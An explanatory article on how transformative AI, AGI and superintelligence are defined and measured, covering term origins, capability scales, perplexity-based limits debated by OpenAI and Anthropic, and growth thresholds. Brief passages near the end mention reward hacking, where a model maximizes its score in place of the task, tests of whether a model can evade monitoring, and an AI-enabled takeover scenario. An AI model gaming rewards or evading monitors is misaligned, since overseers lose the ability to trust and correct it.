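# Stages of transformative AI and how they relate to AGI and superintelligence

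## What do "transformative AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and transformative AI are common names for AI powerful enough to change the course of history. AGI is AI with roughly human-level performance across most cognitive tasks, meaning the work people do by thinking, reading, talking or using a computer. Superintelligence, often written ASI for "artificial superintelligence", is AI far more capable than humans across virtually all of those tasks. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change in society comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The word "transformative" is unrelated to the transformer, the network design inside current language models (AISafety.info).

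The three terms are not stages on a single scale. The definitions of AGI and superintelligence depend only on what a system can do, whereas the definition of transformative AI depends on what AI has changed in the world. In principle, engineers could test for AGI or superintelligence in a laboratory, but checking whether AI is transformative requires looking at farms, factories, armies and wages. AGI and superintelligence are also distinct from each other, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for often using them interchangeably.

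### Where the terms came from

Superintelligence is the oldest of the three ideas, though it began under another name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good wrote that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ..." (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. An "intelligence explosion" would then leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, and expected it to transform society in unimaginable ways.

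The transformation is a forecast, not part of Good's definition. It assumes that somebody sets the machine to designing machines, that somebody builds the designs, and that each generation improves on the last by enough to keep the process going.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later replaced Good's term with "superintelligence". His 1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition people now quote, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reserves the word for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts,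 which is a much higher bar than outperforming any one of them.

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Like Good, Gubrud defined the technology by its abilities and predicted its effects separately, writing that wage labour and global markets would "evaporate as the organizing principles of the world system".

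Hardly anyone noticed the phrase "artificial general intelligence" until it became a book title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a collection on powerful AI with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002. Its working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence", which Goertzel "didn't love tremendously" but preferred to the alternatives. The main alternative was "strong AI", but the philosopher John Searle had already used that for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed disparaging for a chess program as good as Deep Blue. The word "general" alludes to the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure, although Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general. A new name probably helped, because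 human-level AI had been something of a taboo subject for decades, according to the overview *Artificial General Intelligence*. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, uses AGI to mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

"Transformative AI" is the newest of the three terms. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, wanted to know how much AI could matter compared with other causes. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) started from the largest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them, since its likeness to a person was irrelevant to that question. He defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system does not need anything like human consciousness or emotions, or even most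 human abilities. An AI that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were useless at everything else.

In a later note, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who read the definition without knowing the organization's work underestimated the change it describes. They had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and pictured something on that scale, which is far smaller than the first industrial revolution's effect on human life.

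### Ability without effect, and effect without ability

Suppose a company builds a system that can do any desk work a typical person can do, and do it as well. It costs a thousand dollars an hour to run. The company's lawyers are nervous and the government has asked for a delay, so the company doesn't release the system for three years, and only a few dozen employees know about it. If AGI is defined by capability, it arrived on the day the system passed its tests, but if it is defined by effect, it hasn't arrived yet, because everyone outside the company has the same job and the economy grows at the same rate as before.

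Karnofsky expected such cases to be rare. He called transformative AI "for the most part, a less restrictive term" than AGI or superintelligence, because he thought anything with such broad abilities would very likely transform the economy. That is reasonable, but it depends on how people use the AI. Even if AGI is deployed, it might not be transformative. Genewein and colleagues allow that it could be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adjust.

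Conversely, narrow AI could change warfare permanently even if nobody has built AGI. During the Cold War, strategists regarded missile submarines as a stabilising force because an enemy could not find them all, and so could not hope to strike first and escape retaliation. Gubrud feared that swarms of tiny sensors would one day make the oceans transparent. A handful of narrow AI systems could do this instead. One would pick out the traces of submarines in sonar and satellite data, and another would steer thousands of cheap underwater drones that follow each vessel from port. Neither could do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter or booking a train, but navies could no longer hide their submarines, and every nuclear power would have to rethink how to deter an attack.

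Whether a change confined to war counts as transformative depends on the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, would count it in a narrower sense of the word. Their precedent is nuclear weapons, which have few uses but irreversibly altered relations between great powers. Under Karnofsky's definition, such a change would fall short unless it grew into something as large as the industrial revolution, though Karnofsky did name autonomous weapons as one possible route. Both definitions depend on the size of the effect, regardless of how narrow the systems are.

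OpenAI's GDPval may be a milder, real example of the first case. It tests models on realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs, and hundreds of experts helped write it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observes that models, including GPT-5.2, matched the experts soon after the test's release, yet the economic impact of AI remained muted. The ability may have arrived before the effect. Epoch AI favours another explanation, that such tests leave out much of what a job involves, in which case the models never quite had the ability. The example therefore cannot show how long the gap between ability and effect is, but it does show that a high score on a set of work tasks is poor evidence of a changed economy.

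AGI is sometimes defined by its effects, and transformative AI by its capabilities. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a capability definition with an economic measure. But according to leaked documents mentioned in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft treated AGI as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI, which is an effect on one company. Horowitz's 2018 definition of transformative AI, one of those collected by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and doesn't mention society. Karnofsky supplemented the short definition with a longer list of sufficient conditions, some of which describe what AI systems can do. These abilities serve as a proxy, since Karnofsky thought they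 would quite likely bring about the transition, though he said that neither definition strictly implies the other. It is therefore safer to check which test a claim uses than to rely on its label.

### Stages, diffusion and AI research automation

Good and Karnofsky both wrote as if there would be one great change. Genewein and colleagues think there may instead be a series of transformative changes, as AI speeds up one field of science and technology after another. Such a series can be divided into stages. A stage is a period in which society, or one sector of it, works in a distinct way, and a stated test marks its beginning. "Factories could keep running if all the workers left" would work as a test, but "companies use a lot of AI" is too vague.

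A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the computer, has many uses and wide spillovers into other activities. This is a lower bar than Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that it did not, on its own, change the nature of civilisation as the agricultural revolution did. So someone who compares AI to electricity may be making a large claim while denying that AI is transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

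Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use, which was missing in the case of the machine on its racks. It can take a long time. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. They add that software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

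AI research automation is AI doing some or all of the work of improving AI. It is worth naming separately because it can have enormous effects with almost no diffusion. A system that only designs better AI needs just one user, the company that built it, and its first effect is to make AI more capable. The first case would be very different if the secret machine's owners had spent those three years having it work on its successor.

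### Why the choice of term matters

People who agree on the facts can still give dates decades apart because they are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three: when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widespread products and workflows use it; and when it begins to measurably affect things like productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first event, and economists the third. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

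Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment and partly to the framing of the question. Transformative AI is also hard to date because its definition covers both a cause and a result. Open Philanthropy explained that its forecasts were for the point at which developments in AI more or less lock in the change. Similarly, it said, the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had not yet happened. A forecast of when the change will appear in growth figures would give a much later year.

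The disagreement is about more than definitions. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions after they have fixed their definitions. At the start of 2026 the commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who could refer to the same definition, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones.

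The stated goal of AI development has also been shifting. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to prefer "superintelligence" as the name for the goal, and how Microsoft adopted "Humanist Superintelligence". Campaigners went from calling for a pause in AI development to seeking a prohibition in a "Statement on Superintelligence" in late 2025.

Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had. They suggest basing safety and security rules on what systems can do, since a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used. They think labour and education policy can wait for measured effects on the economy, which leave more time to observe and adjust.

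## How are AGI and superintelligence defined by cognitive ability?

To test whether a machine is as able as a human, researchers have to choose the tasks, the humans to compare it with, and how many failures to allow. They have made these choices in very different ways, so the same machine can be AGI on one scale and fall well short of it on another.

### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance, which has five levels, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it does that well. Several later papers start from this scale.

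| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go |
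| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. To rate a system's written English, testers would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction matters most for rare skills. The median adult cannot translate Portuguese into English, so almost any translation program does better. To rate as Competent, a program has to match the median person who knows both languages.

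A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier definitions of AGI, and they place OpenAI's economic definition two levels higher. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that is both general and Superhuman. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. To qualify for a level, a system must have shown the ability, but it does not need a robot body, consciousness or deployment.

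Morris and colleagues don't specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%, since people can't do every task either. They also don't fix the list of tasks, and want testers to keep adding new ones. Supporters of a claim to AGI can therefore never finish proving it, though critics can refute it by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. Supporters can only show that the system passes so many tests that its remaining failures stop mattering.

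*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another complaint from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scale has five grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. They propose five grades of generality instead. The complaint seems fair, because a system that is Competent at half of all cognitive tasks has no obvious place on the scale.

DeepMind researchers returned to the missing tests three years later in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

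The procedure has three steps. First, the system attempts many tasks that test each faculty, using private questions that can't have been in its training data, and an outside party checks the results. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile. Each result needs an error margin, because a model's performance can vary widely between attempts at the same task.

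Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, whether or not they have any particular skill. This group differs from the one in the 2023 scale, so "median human" is a lower bar than in that scale for anything that takes special training.

Burnell and colleagues also leave out a combined score. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however good the rest of its profile, and will probably struggle with some real work. Few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The actual share is higher because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but a system with this profile would still be unusually well-rounded by human standards. No real system has such a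 profile yet. The published examples are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores real systems against that standard. The score covers ten domains, each worth ten percentage points, and a total of 100% is AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by giving people many different mental tests and working out which results rise and fall together.

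| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score doubled in about two years, but three domains contributed nothing to the gain. The most serious failure was in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information, where both models scored zero. The tests for it include recalling the gist of a story later and following a user's preferences without a reminder. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so the 57% score reflects AI in 2025 rather than today.

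The threshold is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A full score would require mastery of every domain tested, which the paper distinguishes from merely having a college degree. The score covers cognitive abilities but not physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast of which jobs AI will automate.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that borrowing the domains from psychology helps keep the threshold fixed, because the people who propose the definition cannot revise the theory behind it. They still have to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how much each domain counts, how to treat memory, and how to combine the scores. The speed domain shows how much these decisions matter. It consists of ten one-point tests, including reaction time and moving a mouse pointer accurately, and a system that failed all ten would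 lose as much as one that knew no mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable.

### Uneven ability

An AI system can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which researchers often call jaggedness. Jaggedness is the main reason a system can meet one definition of AGI but not another, as the following two hypothetical systems illustrate.

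Spiky has full marks in eight of the ten domains and zero in the other two, long-term memory storage and speed. Flat has 80% in all ten. Suppose an accountancy firm takes on both. Spiky takes all day to write a flawless report. The next morning, it has no memory of the client and repeats a mistake that its manager corrected the day before. Flat's work is generally a little worse, but it remembers the correction.

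On the ten-domain score they tie:

$$\frac{8 \times 100 + 2 \times 0}{10} = 80 \qquad \frac{10 \times 80}{10} = 80$$

Neither system is AGI, and their total scores don't distinguish them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% with no memory storage and still be severely impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, goes further and questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities.

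Flat and Spiky tie because their scores are averaged. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, fits that comparison better than an ordinary average does. Flat would still get 80%, but Spiky would get zero. If Spiky scored 1% in each of its weak domains, its geometric mean would rise to about 40%, while its ordinary average would barely change. Which rule is better depends on how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, and that varies from job to job.

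Marks out of 100 are not percentiles, so applying the levels of Morris and colleagues requires an extra assumption, here that full marks in a domain put a system above the median skilled adult. Spiky is then Competent at roughly 80% of tasks, which probably falls short of their "very high percentage". It also can't retain a new skill, and they treat learning as a prerequisite for generality, so Spiky is not Competent AGI. Flat's rating depends on how well people score. If the median skilled adult scores 75% in every domain, Flat is Competent at everything and qualifies as AGI, but if the median is 85%, Flat is Competent at nothing. Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with this same Competent level, so their definition gives the same results.

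Burnell and colleagues would find a significant weakness in Spiky only on memory. They measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and networks. Flat does better by their measure than by anyone else's. Their sample includes people without special skills, so the medians should be lower, and Flat could well beat all ten medians while still falling 20 points short of AGI on the Hendrycks score.

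Neither system is a superintelligence. Spiky would not become one even if it were a thousand times better than any human in the eight domains it is good at, because the usual definitions require a system to outperform humans at virtually everything.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Suppose the firm gives Spiky a file in which it writes notes every evening and which it rereads every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the file a "capability contortion", because it uses a strength (reading a great deal of text at once) to cover for a weakness in memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including any built-in tools, and look only at what it achieves. They admit that this makes the same model seem more intelligent when engineers put better software around it.

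Hendrycks and colleagues object that such workarounds are slow and expensive because the system has to reread everything, and they expect this approach to fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A test could settle this. If Spiky, using its notes, completed a three-month audit as well as a human accountant, it would be hard to argue that it needed the missing memory.

A system counts as AGI only when its last serious weaknesses reach human level. Because AI systems' abilities are uneven, its strengths may be far beyond human level by then. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. The best AI systems may never resemble an average person, although the term "human-level AI" suggests that they will.

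### From top experts to superintelligence

Several terms describe levels of ability between the median human and a superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes three grades of AGI. "Weak" AGI works at the level of an average human. "Partial" AGI does most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy. "Full" AGI can do roughly all human intellectual tasks by itself, at or above expert level, and learns efficiently. Only the weakest grade resembles AGI as Genewein and colleagues use the term.

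Another term, TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI), refers to AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A TED-AI would be better at genetics than the best geneticist and better at tax law than the best tax lawyer. No person comes close to this, because the top expert in one field is usually no better than an ordinary practitioner in another.

A TED-AI is a superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition, because their top level requires only that no individual human can match the system. It may not be one under Genewein and colleagues' definition, because they compare the system with organisations. A company of thousands can design an airliner, which even a brilliant aeronautical engineer can't do alone. Genewein and colleagues place a system that is only as good as human experts across the board between AGI and ASI, and don't give it a name.

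By their standard, an ASI has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It should also work at least ten times faster than they do. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of human work in one year or less, about what a research field or a large corporation could produce in a decade. One ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a TED-AI might qualify if enough copies worked together well. Whether copies would work together that well is part of the question of how AGI could lead to ASI.

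Limiting people to the technology of 2010 keeps the standard fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. It also rules out building an ASI and having it solve the problem. If people could do that, no machine could ever beat them.

Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system would be an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. This could be a much higher bar. For example, a system might design better drugs than any pharmaceutical company, but its designs might still get slightly better when chemists review them, because the chemists catch a problem once in a hundred times. Genewein and colleagues prefer their first definition, partly because the name "human obsolescence" invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking,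 somebody would still have to use it for things people find worthwhile.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns the comparison with groups of experts into a statistical test. For each family of tasks, testers would calculate

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $q_A$ is the AI's average quality, $q_H$ is that of the expert group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them from task to task, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The suggested pass mark is $m = 2$, and a superintelligence has to pass in every family, as well as meeting other conditions such as sustained self-improvement.

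$m$ grows with the number of tasks, even if the AI's lead stays the same. If the AI leads by one point out of 100 and $s$ is ten points, then with 100 tasks $m$ is 1 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, $m$ is 2 and it passes. So the test measures how sure we can be that the AI is ahead, but not by how much. Most definitions of superintelligence, from Good's onwards, require a large lead, so this part of the test would also need a minimum lead.

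### The Legg-Hutter measure

None of these scales shows where human level or superintelligence falls in the whole range of possible intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure that covers the whole range:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that acts and receives rewards. Each $\mu$ is an environment, a task with rules for scoring it, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple tasks more weight, so a task whose shortest program is ten bits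 longer counts for about a thousandth as much. $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), the agent's intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in $E$.

Nobody can calculate this score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out $K$ in every case. The formula is still useful because it makes the scale precise. An ideal agent named AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. AIXI can't run on any computer, but increasingly powerful machines could approximate it.

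$\Upsilon$ has no natural dividing line between its lowest and highest values, and the formula does not mention humans. To place AGI and superintelligence on the scale, someone has to choose a human, find that person's score, and decide how much higher a superintelligence must score. Genewein and colleagues conclude that they don't need sharp thresholds for their purposes, as long as AGI and superintelligence are clearly far apart. That is reasonable for a paper about the routes from one to the other, but a law or contract would need a sharp threshold so that people could tell which side of it a system falls on.

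Because $\Upsilon$ is an average, two agents with very different profiles can have the same value, just as Spiky and Flat do on the ten-domain score. It also gives most of the weight to tasks that a short program can describe, which are not necessarily the ones people care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could count only tasks of human interest. But this hard cut-off would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and someone would have to choose the tasks, as with the other scales.

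### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Where to set thresholds became a policy question in November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman added in a post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

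For a yardstick they suggest perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Language models begin their training by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. Testers can then show the model text it has never seen and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The average error, or loss, is

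$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_i$ after reading the ones before it. $L$ is also the logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In OpenAI's tests on its internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from this stage of training, known as pretraining. He expects more of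 them at a loss of around 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity is a weak basis for a limit "relative to people". It has no known human-level score, and finding one would not help much, since people are rarely asked to guess the next fragment of a company's code. Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property, as a thermometer does for heat. Developers could agree not to go below a loss of 0.7, but nobody could translate that limit into "twice as smart as people".

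Pachocki lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Most importantly, perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, such as learning to reason step by step before answering. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, despite almost three years of progress between them.

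Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compares loss with an in-house version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on the index. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more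 capable o3.

This is strong evidence, because all three models come from one company, so differences between companies' data can't explain it. It shows that Pachocki's approach would have to rely heavily on measurements other than perplexity. It doesn't refute him, because he wanted perplexity used together with other measurements and had already conceded that it misses later training.

Kaplan's two remaining objections concern how companies would react to a limit. They could game the number, as often happens when a measure becomes a target. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan would rather combine several checks: benchmarking the finished model, testing directly whether it can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, having outside auditors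 work inside the companies, and requiring a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

Neither company has decided what would allow development to continue past a limit. Pachocki suggests that developers first reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal leaves open what exactly the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

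## How large must a change in society be to count as a new stage?

Almost every new technology changes something, so a test for a new stage has to include a minimum size of change. Researchers have set that minimum either by comparing AI's effects with famous past changes, such as electricity or the industrial revolution, or by choosing a rate of economic growth. Both methods assume that history has large, distinct steps, and economists disagree about whether it does.

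### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divide transformative AI into three levels and give each a historical analogue.

| Level | Change it could bring about | Analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
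| Radically transformative | The same, but extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

A change is practically irreversible if no group, however motivated, could undo it with the knowledge and resources of the time. Governments could in theory abolish electricity, but healthcare and trade would break down and many people would die. The invention of nuclear weapons is also practically irreversible, because countries cannot forget how to build them.

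The levels depend on breadth, which is how many aspects of life change, and extremity, which is how large the change is for its time, as well as on irreversibility. The QWERTY keyboard shows why irreversibility isn't enough on its own. It dates from 1878, and nobody has managed to replace it even though many people now think the layout is poor, but it didn't bring about a new stage of history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge extremity by measures such as health, income, energy use and the capacity to wage war. Electricity changed very many aspects of life, but when they chart world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, the obvious bend is at the industrial revolution.

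They set aside changes that are extreme but narrow, which are probably rare. A drug that doubled the human lifespan, for example, would start in medicine but soon alter pensions, families and careers.

The middle level has a much lower bar than Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which matches the top level. "Transformative AI" can therefore refer to two different sizes of change, and someone who predicts it by 2030 may be expecting a change as large as electricity or one as large as the industrial revolution. The first industrial revolution changed the six measures of human well-being and empowerment that Open Philanthropy charted far more than the later industrial revolutions, the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

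All three levels depend on AI's potential, whereas a stage begins only when society actually changes.

AI might not pass through the levels in order. Steam power helped start the industrial revolution, but nuclear weapons did not lead directly to any broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a sudden breakthrough could bring radical change without smaller changes beforehand as a warning. They also point out that no single invention clearly caused a change of the largest kind, since the industrial revolution seems to have come from a cluster of technologies and social conditions. AI may be unusual in supplying a whole cluster of technologies by itself, including language, vision and robotics.

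The number of stages so far also depends on how large a change must be to count as one. In his history of technology, Robert Ayres counted five technological transformations since 1770, from the large-scale use of coal to the merging of computers and telecommunications. The first two make up the industrial revolution. If each of the five counts as a stage, a new one has begun every few decades. By Karnofsky's standard, the industrial revolution is the only new stage since the spread of farming.

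### Tests based on economic growth

Defining the change by a growth rate leaves less to judgement. According to Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" in a draft report to mean AI that makes gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) grow by about 20–30% a year. That is roughly ten times the current rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets a similar threshold for "explosive growth" of more than 30% a year.

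If output grows at a yearly rate $g$, the number of years it takes to double is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 3% annual growth, about today's rate, the economy's doubling time $T$ is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, ten times that rate, it is about 2.6 years, and the economy would grow more than 400-fold in 23 years.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes another version of Cotra's definition, which adds the condition that the tenfold acceleration is what would happen if people used the software wherever it was profitable. Only with this condition could AI be transformative in a world that still grows at 3% because regulators have banned the software.

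*Against GDP as a metric* argues against using economic growth to date the arrival of powerful AI at all, because the most important event could happen before growth accelerates. Suppose a government uses AI to seize permanent control of its country and its neighbours, and growth accelerates ten years later. A growth test would date the new stage to a decade after people lost the chance to prevent the takeover. Growth is also a poor measure of narrow transformations, such as a change confined to warfare.

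In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic growth to test how gradual a change is, whatever its size. As Kokotajlo explains on the website of the research group AI Impacts, the change is gradual (a "slow takeoff") if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year.

A change that counts as slow by this definition can still happen quickly. Suppose annual growth rises from 3% to 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and then 100% in successive years. The change counts as slow because output more than doubles in the four years before the final one, but the economy goes from normal to unrecognisable in five years. If growth instead stayed at 3%, rose to 10% for one year and then jumped to 100%, the change would count as fast.

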